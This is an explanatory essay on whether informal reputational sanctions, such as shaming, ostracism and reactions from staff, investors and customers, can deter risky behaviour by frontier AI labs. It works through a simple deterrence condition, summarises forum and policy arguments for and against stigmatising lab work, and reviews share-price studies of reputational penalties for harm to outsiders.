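# Can informal reputational sanctions restrain risky behavior by AI labs and researchers?

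## How disapproval could restrain an AI lab

An informal reputational sanction is a penalty that people impose on someone by thinking less of them and acting on that opinion, without a court or regulator. For example, a merchant who cheats loses trading partners, and a scientist who fakes data may keep their job for a while, but colleagues stop writing papers with them. Lawyers and economists who study these penalties often call them non-legal sanctions, and much of their research is about when the penalties keep people honest without help from the state.

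A handful of companies train the most capable general AI models. Their own leaders warn that the models could slip beyond human control, and few laws specify how careful these companies must be. Disapproval might fill some of the gap. If enough engineers, customers or fellow researchers thought badly of a reckless company and acted on it, the company would suffer some harm. It is much harder to say whether the harm would be enough to change a decision.

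### What separates it from a fine

Someone with legal authority imposes a legal penalty under a rule, and the target can usually appeal. A fine is the clearest example. Since 2 August 2026, the European Commission has been able to fine providers of the most advanced AI models up to 3% of their worldwide annual turnover, though its AI Office prefers to start with technical talks. A lawsuit depends on liability, the legal duty to pay for harm one has caused. Licensing requires a company to get permission before it acts.

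Licensing can blur the line between public disapproval and state control. Under a framework that the US government calls voluntary, companies give officials access to their top models before release. *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System*, from the Center for American Progress, argues that the framework is voluntary in name only. If that is right, a lab that holds back a model at the government's request is obeying the state, and we should not credit public disapproval for the delay.

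Informal sanctions have no preset size, no burden of proof and no appeals process. That is one reason to call them noisy, as *A Reputational Theory of Corporate Law* (Shapira, 2014) does. Outsiders rarely know exactly what happened inside a company, so they may punish too hard or too softly, or punish the wrong firm.

The most familiar forms of disapproval are shaming, which means publicly accusing a person or company of wrongdoing, and ostracism, which means refusing to work, publish or associate with someone because of their conduct. Shaming spreads news of the conduct and ostracism penalizes it, and either can be common without the other.

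### The labs, and what risky behavior means for them

A frontier lab is a company that trains the most capable general AI models. *Toward a Federal Framework*, a comparison of AI laws by the Washington think tank CSIS, names five companies that have agreed to let a US government center test their models before public release: OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI. Third Way's *What Are Frontier AI Models* also lists a model from the Chinese developer DeepSeek. People whose disapproval might restrain an American company may have little influence over DeepSeek, which is based in Hangzhou.

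Risky behavior, for these companies, means saving time or money on safety in a way that raises the chance of serious harm. According to CSIS, US state bills define catastrophic risk by thresholds of more than 50 to 100 deaths and more than $1 billion in damage, and they cover dangers such as biological weapons, cyberattacks and, in most bills, loss of control over the AI. The behavior that raises these risks can look routine inside a lab. For example, a lab might give its testers one week when they asked for four, or release a model before fixing a known problem.

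A lab may also break a promise. Most of the large labs have published a safety framework, which sets out the dangerous abilities the company will look for in its models and the protections it will add if it finds them. OpenAI's Preparedness Framework and Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy are examples. These began as voluntary commitments, meaning safety promises that are not legally binding, and a company can rewrite its own promise. *Silent Revision* (2026) measures undisclosed changes that developers made to their frameworks. A lab can also become careless without deciding to. *The Normalization of Deviance in AI Development* (2026) takes its title from a term in the study of accidents for what happens when people skip a step, nothing goes wrong, and skipping it becomes routine.

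Few legal rules restrain risky behavior by AI labs. The US federal government does not regulate how companies develop frontier models. The American Enterprise Institute's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) compares the laws of California, New York and Illinois, which center on transparency, safety frameworks and incident reports. California's law creates no new liability for harm, according to Skadden's *Landmark California AI Safety Legislation May Serve as a Model* (2025). In September 2026 the labs signed a voluntary accord at the White House to police themselves. On 2 December, VandeHei and Allen (2026) reported in *Top AI builders are telling us plainly* that there were still no new laws and no real enforcement.

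### How disapproval reaches a lab

Disapproval can restrain a lab only if it comes from an audience that has something the lab wants, whether staff, customers, investors, peers, officials or the public. *From Disclosure to Self-Referential Opacity* (2026), a study of weak points in AI governance, concludes that labs have no forum where they must justify their safety decisions. The nearest substitute for such a forum is an audience with some leverage over the lab.

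Staff see a lab's conduct most closely, and they can respond by resigning or refusing to work on a particular project. Recruits can turn down offers. Few people know how to train a frontier model, so replacing them takes time, which is usually what the lab hoped to save by taking the risk. But a safety researcher who resigns in protest also leaves the lab with one fewer person likely to object next time. *From Disclosure to Self-Referential Opacity* notes that when key people leave a lab, as happened at OpenAI in 2024, no outside mechanism compensates for the loss.

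Customers can switch to a rival's model. A lab won't notice a single user leaving, but it will notice losing a bank or a government department. Cibralic, Predd and Girven (2026), in *Looking Beyond the Government’s Regulatory Toolkit*, suggest that major purchasers write safety criteria into their buying rules. But customers mostly care whether the product will hurt them, so a bank may drop a model that leaks its clients' data and keep one that would help a stranger build a weapon.

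If investors expect a lab to lose sales or staff over a scandal, they pay less for its shares, and a lab that sells shares to buy computing power must then sell a larger stake to raise the same amount. Cibralic and colleagues propose that investors and insurers ask about safety before they commit. Share prices react to misconduct, although a VoxEU column on firms fined by regulators reports no reaction when the victims did not trade with the firm.

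A lab's peers, meaning other labs and the wider research community, can stop sharing findings with it, decline joint projects, or stop inviting its people to events. They also have a selfish reason to care, since one lab's disaster would hurt them all. *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* (2025) warns that an "AI Three Mile Island" could devastate the entire sector, by analogy with the 1979 reactor accident in Pennsylvania that soured the American public on nuclear power. But the paper rightly calls this a collective action problem. A lab that rushes keeps the whole gain but bears only part of the damage to the industry's reputation, while a rival that spends money or goodwill on criticizing it shares the benefit with everyone else.

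Officials may also take notice of disapproval. A minister who distrusts a lab can leave it out of a consultation or give a contract to another company. This probably matters more in Washington than it would under settled rules, since Axios' *AI+ Government* describes a White House that shapes the industry through case-by-case interventions. Once an official uses a legal power, the sanction is no longer informal, even if it began with the official's bad opinion of the lab.

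The general public has little direct power over a lab. Its opinion matters mainly because it influences the other audiences, who would rather not explain to friends or voters why they deal with a widely despised company.

### The company and the people inside it

Disapproval can target the lab or a person who works there. Shapira distinguishes individual from organizational reputation, and for AI the two differ in almost every respect that affects deterrence.

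One would expect disapproval to restrain individual researchers much more easily than companies. A large company can recover from a month of bad publicity by hiring new people and releasing a better product, but a researcher has a long career in a field where future employers will ask around. The researcher also gains far less from taking the risk, because most of the profit from a rushed release goes to the company and its shareholders. The person who agreed to shorten the tests may get only a bonus and their manager's gratitude.

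Some features of AI labs weaken the effect of disapproval. Hundreds of people work on a frontier model, and outsiders seldom learn who approved what, so each person bears little of the blame. A lab can also pay its staff well enough to make up for some disapproval from their peers. Chief executives are easier to blame because the public knows their names, but they may own enough of the company to profit from the risks it takes.

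People also differ in whether they fear the consequences of disapproval or just want their colleagues' respect. An engineer who runs the full set of tests only because a leak about skipped ones could end their career loses that reason if there is no chance of a leak. An engineer who would be embarrassed to show teammates a half-done job still has a reason, because the teammates see the work whether or not any journalist does. Shapira's article likewise discusses moral sanctions separately from reputational ones. Companies do not feel embarrassment, so a lab has this motive only through the people who run it and work in it, and its hiring may therefore matter as much as its press coverage.

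### When a sanction deters

Setting that second motive aside for a moment, the logic of fear fits in one line. Call G the gain from the risky act, p the chance that the relevant audience learns of it, and L the loss that the audience then imposes. The sanction deters the act when

G < p × L

In words, the gain has to be smaller than the loss multiplied by the chance of suffering it. This is the deterrence condition.

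As an invented example, suppose a lab can gain 100 million dollars by skipping a month of tests but would lose 200 million if its audience found out. If the probability of discovery, p, is 0.3, the expected loss is 0.3 × 200 million, or 60 million dollars, so skipping the tests is profitable. If p is 0.6, the expected loss is 120 million dollars, so skipping them is unprofitable. The break-even point is p = 0.5. The higher chance of discovery deters the lab even though the audience is no angrier and the lab is no more virtuous. An angrier audience could also deter the lab at p = 0.3, but it would have to impose a loss of more than 333 million dollars.

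When several audiences could punish a lab, the expected losses from each add up. Staff might be almost certain to learn of the skipped tests but able to impose only a modest loss, while customers would probably never hear of them but could do great damage if they did. Even if neither expected loss would deter the lab alone, the two together may.

The condition also assumes that a careful lab escapes blame, but noisy sanctions can fall on careful labs too. In the earlier case where p is 0.6, if the audience also has a 0.2 chance of wrongly blaming a careful lab, skipping the tests raises the chance of punishment by only 0.4. Running the tests then saves the lab 80 million dollars in expected losses but forgoes a gain of 100 million, so skipping them is profitable again. If the audience condemned every lab regardless of what it did, its disapproval would deter none of them.

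*Can Media Act as a Soft Regulator of Safe AI Development?* (2025) reaches a similar conclusion by simulating populations of self-interested AI creators and users. The only penalty for an unsafe product is the reputation its creator loses when the media report it. Media coverage could lead creators to build safe products and users to trust them, but it failed when the reporting was too unreliable, when following the news cost users too much, or when safety cost too much. The first two conditions weaken the link between bad conduct and punishment, and the third corresponds to a large G. The model may overstate how well reputation works in practice, because the people at risk in it are the product's own users, who can refuse to use it. A pandemic or a cyberattack could hurt people who never had that choice.

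Most of the argument over whether disapproval can restrain AI labs is about what determines L, p and G. L depends on whether the people who disapprove control anything the lab needs, and on whether they care about harm to strangers. p depends on how much outsiders can see, and legal reporting duties do not settle that. OpenAI left one incident in May 2026 unreported, according to the Institute for Law & AI's *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting—If We're Lucky*, perhaps because the scope of the European duty is unclear. G is larger when a rival is ready to take the business a cautious lab gives up, and smaller when the engineers who would have to do the risky work don't want to be the sort of person who does it.

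## Four views of what disapproval can achieve

People who worry about AI have argued for years about whether to use disapproval against the labs. Much of the argument takes place on LessWrong and the Effective Altruism Forum, discussion sites whose members took the dangers of advanced AI seriously well before most politicians did. Effective altruists try to work out how to do the most good with their money and careers. The argument can get personal because many members have friends, housemates or former colleagues at OpenAI, Anthropic or Google DeepMind, and a proposal to shun lab staff may apply to those people.

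Some people think disapproval can restrain AI labs, and others think it is too weak to matter. A third group thinks it makes things worse, and a fourth wants it only alongside inspection and law. Many people hold more than one of these views.

### Disapproval can restrain the labs

Geoffrey Miller, an evolutionary psychologist at the University of New Mexico, makes the boldest case for what disapproval can achieve. Miller's May 2023 essay begins with forecasts of artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do most mental work as well as people can. When AGI arrives depends on how hard it is to build and on how much talent, money and hardware companies put into it. Forecasters argue about the difficulty and mostly assume that the resources will keep growing. Miller thought that moral stigma could cut off those resources. He used "stigma" to mean that the public comes to see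 the work as evil and the people who do it as tainted, which goes beyond a drop in prestige.

Miller thought the supply of AI talent was especially vulnerable to disapproval. Researchers in fields such as behavior genetics have faced hostility for decades, and those who stay tend to be stubborn and thick-skinned. AI researchers, by contrast, are used to admiration and high pay, and their skills can also get them good jobs in gaming or cybersecurity. He expected that once the public saw AI research as evil, friends, landlords and even spouses would turn away from the people doing it, and that most of these researchers might then change fields.

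Labs could lose funding in a similar way. Many investors already avoid weapons, tobacco and gambling, and Miller saw no reason why they could not avoid AI too. If a small lab inside a giant company became notorious, investors would start to avoid the whole company, until its managers had to choose between keeping the lab and protecting the share price. Suppliers, from chip sellers and cloud providers to accountants and caterers, would face the same pressure.

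Stigma could also make laws easier to pass. Miller pointed out that governments found it fairly easy to ban chemical weapons after the public had seen what mustard gas did in the First World War, and to ban human cloning once people found the idea repellent. Miller thought public anger was more likely to start with unemployed lawyers and programmers than with fears of extinction, since they would have free time and some savings. Outrage at sexual chatbots or at an attack carried out with AI could also contribute.

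In the 2023 essay, Miller forecast a backlash without taking a position on whether it would be good. By 2025 Miller was calling for one. Critics cannot touch the salaries or shares of lab staff, Miller wrote, but "we can at least undercut the social status and moral prestige" of their jobs. Miller argued that elections and treaties would take too long, and that a boycott would not work because hundreds of millions of people would have to give up Gmail or Windows. Miller would stigmatize only people trying to build general AI, not the makers of self-driving cars.

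Miller wants to raise L, the loss that follows exposure in the deterrence condition, in a way that the lab can't easily compensate. An employer can pay someone more to make up for a hostile newspaper column, but it is much harder to pay them enough to make up for a sister who won't return their calls. Miller would also offer people a way to regain acceptance, by leaving and telling the public what they had seen. This matters because someone who expects to remain an outcast whatever they do has no reason to stop.

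A milder proposal, posted on the same forums, relies on AI researchers rather than the general public. It asks them to "frown upon" groups that build ever larger models with little regard for safety. The proposer argued that a small research community has real power over its members. Senior people can steer students away from a reckless group, decline to work with it, and stop sharing tacit knowledge, the practical know-how that isn't in published papers. Groups with a good safety record would get better applicants.

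The proposer preferred norms to rules because norms are harder to dodge. If a government capped the number of parameters in a model (the adjustable numbers that training sets), developers might store each one more precisely to get more out of the permitted total. If someone designed a chip that trained small models efficiently but large ones poorly, developers might join many small models together. Getting around a norm requires deceiving the whole profession, including members of one's own team who might talk. Norms are also inexpensive, and in a small field they can change faster than a legislature can act.

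One worry is that only the careful groups would slow down, and the others would take the lead. The proposer had two answers. First, labs rely on one another's insights, so a slowdown at DeepMind would also hold back its less scrupulous rivals. Second, if a group pressed on, other researchers could cut it off from recruits, joint projects and know-how, which should reduce its advantage. The proposer conceded that a group the community has shut out completely no longer has any reason to care what the community thinks.

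The first of those answers depends on labs continuing to learn from one another. If a lab keeps its methods secret, its rivals lose less when it slows down. But it still has to hire from the same pool of people, who probably take know-how with them when they change labs.

Miller's plan and the milder one both assume that the people who disapprove control something a lab can't do without, and that they will withhold it. Miller's plan also depends on researchers caring what people outside their profession think. If they care only about their colleagues' opinion, and their colleagues admire them, the rest of the world can call them evil without much effect.

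### Disapproval is too weak

One reader objected to the proposal to frown on large models because the models are useful and people pay for them. Companies buy huge numbers of chips to serve these customers, and frowning only on researchers would not reduce that revenue. Critics would also have to frown on everyone who uses the models, and those users want better models every year.

Another critic thought the work would move to other labs. If Google shut its AI labs, Meta would continue the work, and if Meta shut its labs too, OpenAI would. If all three closed, a Chinese company such as Baidu would start announcing the breakthroughs. The critic argued that progress in AI is fairly easy because researchers have several promising approaches at any time, and even programming errors tend to slow a model's training without ruining it. The critic thought only a total freeze would delay progress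 by more than a couple of months.

The proposer replied that if 10% of researchers refused to work on very large models, companies would at least have fewer people to build them. Perhaps 20% of the researchers at major companies would be enough to gain five years, though the proposer called that number a wild guess. The two sides disagree about how many people would have to refuse, and for how long, to affect a lab.

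A related objection to Miller's forecast is that AI differs from the things people have managed to stigmatize. Human cloning promised uncertain gains and needed rare skills, whereas AGI promises enormous gains and runs on computers that every other industry uses. "AI" also covers so much that disgust may not spread in the way Miller expects. If a company sells a chatbot that appalls people, they may blame that company while the larger labs join in the condemnation and look respectable by comparison. Cybercrime is also heavily stigmatized but shows no sign of shrinking. Miller replied that the great benefits of AGI are speculative, and that the public would stop believing in them if it came to see the work as evil.

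In July 2024 Dominik Hermle and Anton Leicht made a more systematic version of the case, starting with the companies' backers. Only the technology giants and a few large investors can supply the enormous sums a lab needs to stay at the frontier, and they want a return. If they suspect a lab might hold back a finished model out of concern for the public, they would do better to fund one that wouldn't. A lab that starts out cautious therefore has to behave like any other profit-seeking company, or it loses its computing power and drops out of the race.

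Hermle and Leicht used the OpenAI crisis of November 2023 as an illustration. The nonprofit board tried to remove the chief executive, Sam Altman, and by their account Microsoft came close to taking over most of the company's staff and computing power within hours. They concluded that outsiders had misjudged who held power in the company, and that a more elaborate corporate structure would not have changed that. They didn't think the lesson was that Altman is unusually cunning.

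Hermle and Leicht drew the same conclusion about safety frameworks, which "can and will easily be discarded once they become inconvenient". At the time, Meta had published no framework, and they saw no sign that this had hurt its business, which weakens some people's hope that public anger would hold companies to their frameworks. Brittney Gallagher of the Midas Project, a group that tracks changes to the labs' safety policies, quotes their prediction in *AI companies are testing the limits of their own safety commitments* (2026) and counts Anthropic's decision to drop its pledge to pause as support for it.

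Breaking a promise makes a company look hypocritical to its own staff and to officials, and it may face claims that it misled customers or shareholders. It will also have built teams and procedures around the promised policy, which large organizations are slow to dismantle. The claims by customers and shareholders are legal ones, however, so they support the case for law at least as much as the case for disapproval.

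The pessimists can accept that stigma hurts and still think that G, the gain from going ahead, is far larger, because the customers and backers who determine G don't share the critics' disapproval. Hermle and Leicht's argument also assumes that backers can move their money to another lab. If every lab faced the same disapproval at the same time, investors would gain much less by moving to a less careful one. Miller hopes for this, but it would require a stigma that crosses borders and that investors themselves feel.

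### Disapproval does harm

Suppose a lab employs 100 engineers, 20 of whom worry about the dangers of their work. Critics start to shun everyone who works there. The 80 who aren't worried think the critics are cranks and keep working. Ten of the worried ones leave, and the lab replaces them with ten people who heard the criticism before they applied and didn't mind it. The lab still has 100 engineers, but it has lost half of those who worried about the dangers.

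Stigma works best on people who respect those imposing it, which limits its effect on AI researchers. Those who agree that AI could be catastrophic feel the disapproval strongly, but those who think the worry is silly hardly notice it and may even enjoy provoking their critics.

The targets may also stop listening. In one LessWrong thread about whether to call lab staff evil, somebody brought up Adolf Eichmann. An OpenAI researcher who works on alignment (making AI systems do what people intend) replied that such comparisons gave no reason to engage with the people making them, and that radicals often delay the causes they support. Several members who thought the labs' work indefensible still disliked calling the people doing it evil. One of them proposed applying the word to the work but not the person. Researchers can stop doing the work, but calling them evil closes off conversation and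 gives them nothing to change.

Miller found this unpersuasive, replying that critics had been talking politely to AI developers for a decade and the labs had only sped up. In Miller's view, the time to polarize people is while critics still have some leverage.

The people who worry most about AI are a much smaller group than the people building it, and a small group that shuns a larger one may end up isolated itself. Defenders of stigma have two replies. The first is that people can care a great deal about their standing in a small group they belong to, whatever the rest of the world thinks. One forum member cited their own experience of becoming vegan under pressure from people they admired. The second is that, according to opinion polls, most of the public is already worried, but the worried don't know they are the majority. People who think they are alone in disapproving tend to keep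 quiet.

Shaming can also make labs more secretive. A lab that publishes its test results and admits its mistakes gives critics more to quote than one that publishes nothing, so indiscriminate anger falls hardest on the most open labs. An employee who has seen something alarming may also hesitate to report it if that means admitting to having helped with it.

### The argument over working inside the labs

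Much of this depends on whether careful people do any good inside a lab. 80,000 Hours, a nonprofit that gives career advice to people who want to do good, sets out the case that they can in *Should you work at a frontier AI company?* (2023, substantially revised in August 2024). Researchers at a lab can study stronger models, with more computing power and better-informed colleagues, than they could elsewhere. A responsible lab can also set an example, as 80,000 Hours thinks Anthropic did when its 2023 safety framework influenced OpenAI and Google DeepMind to write their own.

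Its advisers also suggest that an employee can become part of a company's "conscience" by raising complaints, speaking to colleagues and, if necessary, resigning. But they expect that such efforts usually won't make a difference, and they advise readers not to take a job mainly to change a company's culture.

They also acknowledge the drawbacks. They call the simple argument against joining a frontier lab "very powerful", since most jobs there speed up the arrival of systems that nobody yet knows how to make safe. High pay makes it hard to leave. People's opinions drift toward those of the people around them, and not always because of good arguments. Until May 2024, OpenAI also used financial pressure to get departing employees to sign agreements not to criticize it.

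A common defense of taking such a job is that somebody else would do it anyway. 80,000 Hours finds this weak, because a company that makes someone an offer probably expects them to do the work better than the next candidate, and the high salaries suggest that labs are short of good people.

That point complicates every view. If good people are scarce, refusing to work at a lab slows it down, which supports Miller's case and weakens the claim that stigma achieves nothing. But scarcity also makes each careful employee more valuable inside the lab. If good people are easy to replace, the lab loses no speed when a careful person leaves, and its staff becomes less careful. The worst outcome in the invented example above depended on the ten replacements being available at once.

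The opposite view is that employing careful people benefits a lab. Remmelt Ellen (2024), in *Why I think it's net harmful to do technical safety research*, argues that a lab that looks serious about safety can more easily recruit idealistic engineers, lobby politicians and win customers. Ellen calls this safety-washing. Methods for controlling a model also tend to make it a better product, and managers under commercial pressure can reassign a safety researcher to other work. Miller more harshly describes much safety work as a well-paid way of helping humanity "without upsetting my Bay Area roommates".

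Ellen's other target was 80,000 Hours, which lists jobs at the labs. In the discussion that followed, one participant asked whether this had a halo effect, giving the labs some of 80,000 Hours' reputation for wanting to do good. A staff member disagreed with Ellen, replying that a lab job, sometimes even one outside safety, could be the best career step for some readers.

Ellen thought they should consider the whole community, because one engineer's decision changes little. If a whole community stopped recommending these jobs and explained why, the public would learn that people who understood the danger had withdrawn their approval. Ellen would prefer to see "less talented sketchy-looking people" take the jobs, apparently because outsiders would act sooner if a lab's staff were obviously careless.

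Another participant argued that the opinions of an organization's members tend to converge, so a lab where some people keep saying the technology could kill everyone will take the idea more seriously than a lab where nobody does. A worried engineer may also have more influence than a worried safety researcher, because colleagues can dismiss the safety researcher as someone whose job is to worry.

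Others doubt that insiders can raise the alarm when it matters. Labs can restrict their most sensitive information to senior staff, which keeps it from recent recruits. A whistleblower usually gets only one chance, since even a company that can't fire them can move them away from anything important. So they wait for unmistakable evidence, which may come too late or never. Ellen thinks insiders should act sooner, on more ordinary wrongs such as the use of copyrighted books in training.

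As a compromise, some critics of the labs have suggested that people who join a lab to make it safer, but privately think the world should stop building such systems, should say so in public. The community would praise those who did and distrust those who kept quiet. A researcher at Google DeepMind replied that someone who said such things on a podcast would probably lose permission to speak to the media. Worse, senior managers might come to see safety staff as troublemakers. The researcher wanted influence with those managers more than publicity, and thought it better to make the case internally.

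A former employee of OpenAI and DeepMind once agreed with that but later changed their mind. People in large organizations mostly watch what everyone else is willing to say, so those who work quietly from within help keep the subject taboo. But if people have to speak out to be respected, some will exaggerate their views, and then outsiders can't tell how worried the experts really are.

The view that disapproval does harm depends on the premises that the people it drives away are mostly people the critics would want to keep, and that those people change what a lab does while they are there. If they change nothing, their departure does little harm, and the lab loses some of the respectability they gave it.

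### Disapproval helps alongside inspection and law

Some people who expect little from voluntary promises still want labs to make them. In *Thoughts on responsible scaling policies and regulation*, for example, the author doubts that all labs will adopt such policies or that anyone will oversee them adequately, and thinks the public should demand more safety than companies will volunteer. (Many people use Anthropic's term, responsible scaling policy, for any lab's safety framework.) But a published policy gives critics a shared subject to argue about. It is easier to ask whether a lab ran the tests in its own policy, and to press for better tests if it did, than to do much with a general charge of recklessness.

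The same author expects voluntary policies to make effective regulation more likely, and would otherwise have serious reservations about them. Peter Wildeford's *The promises and perils of voluntary commitments for AI safety* gives some precedent for this in aviation, where airlines, through their trade associations, adopted safety practices that later became the basis for federal rules.

Hermle and Leicht take the opposite view of the same documents. They think safety frameworks reassure politicians who might otherwise act, and that a legislature starting from the companies' drafts has already accepted the companies' idea of what the law should cover. Both sides want legislation, but they disagree about whether arguing over promises builds or uses up the political will to pass it.

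Disapproval also needs somebody to establish the facts. In February 2026 OpenAI released a coding model, GPT-5.3-Codex, which it rated highly capable in cybersecurity. Critics said that OpenAI's own framework therefore required protections against the model acting contrary to its makers' intentions. OpenAI answered that the wording was ambiguous and that the protections applied only to models that could also work alone for long periods. Two outside analysts found nothing ambiguous in the wording. Gallagher notes that no independent body could settle the question before the release. Most customers and officials won't read a framework to decide who is right, so a company with a somewhat plausible excuse can often wait for the argument to fade.

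Gallagher proposes more than inspection, because an inspector who checks a company against its own weak rules will find that it complied. She compares the labs with public companies in the United States, whose accounting standards come from an independent board supervised by a federal regulator. An AI lab writes its own standards, decides whether it has met them, and can change them afterwards.

Law may in turn need disapproval. The maximum penalty under California's AI safety law is $1 million per violation. Gallagher compares that with OpenAI's valuation of $730 billion, which is 730,000 times as large. The fine won't deter a company that size, but an official finding that it broke the law might, if engineers and customers took the finding seriously.

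Miller's 2023 essay partly overlaps with this view. Miller wrote that laws formalize moral judgments people have already made, and that a public which thought AGI research was evil would report violations, making mass surveillance unnecessary. But Miller would rely mainly on stigma for now, because treaties are slow, while people who see disapproval as a complement think it achieves little until someone can check the facts.

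In the deterrence condition, inspectors raise p, the chance that the relevant audience learns of the risky act. They should also reduce the number of careful labs blamed by mistake, which matters just as much. For this to work, public anger at the labs has to put enough pressure on officials that they build the inspection system. While the labs police themselves, someone who thinks disapproval works only alongside inspection has little to offer.

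### The questions on which the views part

Most of these disagreements come down to questions that evidence can help to answer.

- Who is harmed? If customers and investors do little when the victims are strangers, the case for disapproval has to rest on other audiences.
- How do professionals respond to the judgment of their peers? Miller expects AI researchers to crack under stigma because they are not used to it. They might also just find new friends who approve of their work.
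- How much power do staff have? Even if they are hard to replace, enough of them would have to act together.
- What can outsiders see? If they see only what the labs choose to publish, the most open labs will take most of the blame.
- What happens when rivals ignore the disapproval? Hermle and Leicht think that a lab which gives way to pressure loses its backers to one that doesn't. The proposal to frown on large models assumes that a slowdown at one lab slows the others too.
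- When does shaming backfire? People may change their conduct, hide it or dig in, and the choice may depend on whether critics condemn the act or the person. Experiments can test some of this.
- How much can disapproval do without legal backing? If it needs an inspector to establish the facts, or a credible threat of law behind it, then critics should spend most of their effort on getting those. If it works well enough alone, they can start with the people they know.

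## Whether markets punish harm to outsiders

A bank that cheats its customers can expect to lose some of them, but one that launders money for a drug gang may lose very few, since its other customers' savings are as safe as before. Economists have spent decades measuring this difference, mostly with share prices. Their results bear on whether customers and investors would punish an AI lab for endangering people who have no dealings with it.

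### How to measure a reputational loss

The usual method is the event study, which estimates how much a piece of news changed a company's value. Researchers start by finding the day on which investors learned the news, and then estimate what the company's shares would have done without it. Shares tend to move with the market as a whole. So researchers use past prices, often about a year of them, to see how closely this company's shares follow the market, and predict a normal return from that:

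normal return = α + β × market return

Here α is the shares' usual daily drift, and β is how strongly they respond to market moves. The abnormal return is the actual return minus the normal one. The sum of the abnormal returns over the few days around the news is the percentage of its value that the company lost because of the news.

Some of that loss is only the legal bill. A company that has to pay a fine and compensate its victims is worth less by that amount, even if nobody thinks worse of it. So the last step is a subtraction:

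reputational loss = fall in market value − fines − compensation − other expected legal costs

The remainder estimates what shareholders expect to lose because customers, lenders and suppliers will deal with the company on worse terms.

Suppose a company is worth £10 billion, with an α of zero and a β of 1.2. On the day a regulator announces a penalty, the market rises 0.5%, so the shares should rise 0.6%. They fall 2.4% instead. The abnormal return is −3%, a loss of £300 million. If the fine and compensation come to £40 million, the remaining £260 million is the reputational loss.

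The hard part of measuring a reputational penalty is subtracting legal costs from the company's loss in market value. In the United States, news of misconduct often comes out over years, first as a rumor, then through an investigation, charges, a settlement and private lawsuits. Investors start estimating the final cost long before anyone knows it, so researchers have to estimate what investors expected.

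### What British fines did to share prices

Armour, Mayer and Polo (2015), in *Regulatory Sanctions and Reputational Damage in Financial Markets*, avoided most of this guesswork by studying Britain. From 2001 to January 2011, the Financial Services Authority (then the financial regulator) and the London Stock Exchange normally announced a case only after they had finished it and set the penalty. Shareholder lawsuits were very rare in Britain, so investors learned of the misconduct and the full penalty on the same day.

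The researchers began with 341 announcements, of which 83 concerned listed companies or their subsidiaries. They dropped cases where the press had already learned of the investigation, where the compensation was not yet known, or where other company news might have moved the share price. That left 40 cases. In 26 of them, the company had wronged its own customers or investors, for example by selling unsuitable mortgage products or withholding bad news from shareholders. In the other 14, the victims were third parties.

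| Average, as % of company value | Change in share value | Fine | Compensation | Reputational loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All 40 cases | −1.68 | 0.15 | 0.12 | 1.41 |
| Customers or investors harmed (26) | −2.62 | 0.13 | 0.18 | 2.31 |
| Third parties harmed (14) | +0.24 | 0.19 | 0 | none |

The paper's best-known finding, that reputational losses are nearly nine times the size of fines, comes from the first row, which averages two very different groups. When the victims were customers or investors, the loss was about eighteen times the fine. When they were third parties, share prices rose slightly, though the rise could easily be due to chance. Armour and colleagues suggest that investors may have been relieved that the company had not cheated its own customers.

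Share prices might also have fallen because investors expected lower profits once the misconduct stopped. To check, the researchers compared cases where wronging customers clearly made money, such as mis-selling, with cases where it didn't, such as poor protection of clients' data. They found no difference in the share-price losses, which fits damaged trust better than lost profit.

The 14 third-party cases are the weak point. Seven were failures to report transactions properly, and four were lapses in checks against money laundering. These breaches have no visible victim, and customers who overlook them might not overlook deaths. The result for customer and investor wrongs is also less solid than the table suggests. When Armour and colleagues added back 40 messier cases, the fall after those wrongs halved to 1.32%, while the fall after third-party wrongs was still about zero.

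### What pollution did to share prices

Pollution is a closer comparison for AI because it can do visible harm, and most of the people it harms have no dealings with the company. Karpoff, Lott and Wehrly (2005), in *The Reputational Penalties for Environmental Violations*, found that companies that broke environmental laws lost market value, but the losses were about as large as the legal penalties.

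The asset manager Mirova gives the numbers in a summary with the same title. The researchers measured returns over the two days around the first press report of each of 478 violations between 1980 and 2000. Shares fell an average of 1.69% when that report was of an allegation and 1.58% when it was of formal charges. In the 148 cases with penalty figures, the average fine or damage award was $13.2 million, and the average cost of cleanup and compliance was $93.6 million. Those costs came to 2.26% of a company's value, while the average share-price loss was 0.62%. When Karpoff and colleagues left out cases that first became public at settlement, they could attribute about a fifth of the share-price loss to reputation, and that portion was statistically indistinguishable from zero.

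Investors seem to have been pricing in the fine. The losses varied with its eventual size, not with the type of harm. Karpoff and Lott had earlier found that in fraud cases, where the victims trade with the company, lost reputation made up more than 90% of the penalty.

Fourteen years later, Brady, Evans and Wehrly (2019), in *Reputational penalties for environmental violations*, repeated the analysis on the old data, with the same result, and then applied it to newer cases, where share prices fell by less. The reputational penalty was again insignificant on average. This is not a fully independent check, since Wehrly worked on both papers. In the newer cases, the average legal penalty had risen but had shrunk relative to the value of the companies paying it. This is discouraging because legal penalties accounted for nearly all the punishment polluters received.

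Some evidence suggests that markets do punish harm to outsiders. Flammer (2013) found that share prices fell when companies harmed the environment and rose when they announced eco-friendly projects, and expected such reactions to depend on a society's norms. But a fall could reflect an expected fine rather than disgust at the harm. A study of S&P 100 companies that Mirova also summarizes separates the two better, because it looked at bursts of online criticism that carried no direct cost. Share prices still fell, by 0.32% for criticism over product liability and 0.33% for criticism over corporate governance. Both kinds of criticism concern people who deal with the company, as customers or shareholders, so these falls fit the pattern in the British data.

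### Why a stranger's anger costs so little

A customer who learns that a bank mis-sells mortgages has a selfish reason to leave, because they might be next. Lenders who learn that a company hides bad news charge it higher interest, because they might not be repaid. In both cases people penalize the company by protecting their own money, so nobody has to organize them or appeal to their consciences.

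People who live downstream of a polluting steel factory may be far angrier than any bank customer, but they have no business to withdraw because they don't buy from the factory or lend to it. Its customers still get the same steel at the same price. Customers can punish the factory out of sympathy, but this requires a sacrifice for strangers, and evidence from share prices suggests that too few of them make it.

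In their VoxEU column, Armour and colleagues argued that regulators should fine companies much more heavily for harming third parties, because the market adds nothing to the fine in those cases. In the deterrence condition, L is already large when the victims are customers, but the law has to supply nearly all of it when they are outsiders.

An event study that finds no effect on share prices can miss reputational effects in several ways. Share prices reflect expected profit, so colleagues' contempt for a chief executive matters only if investors expect it to reduce profit. News moves a price only when it surprises investors, so a company they already distrust may lose no value when its misconduct is proven. The samples also include only companies that were caught, so the studies cannot show how many firms, if any, behave well because they fear disgrace.

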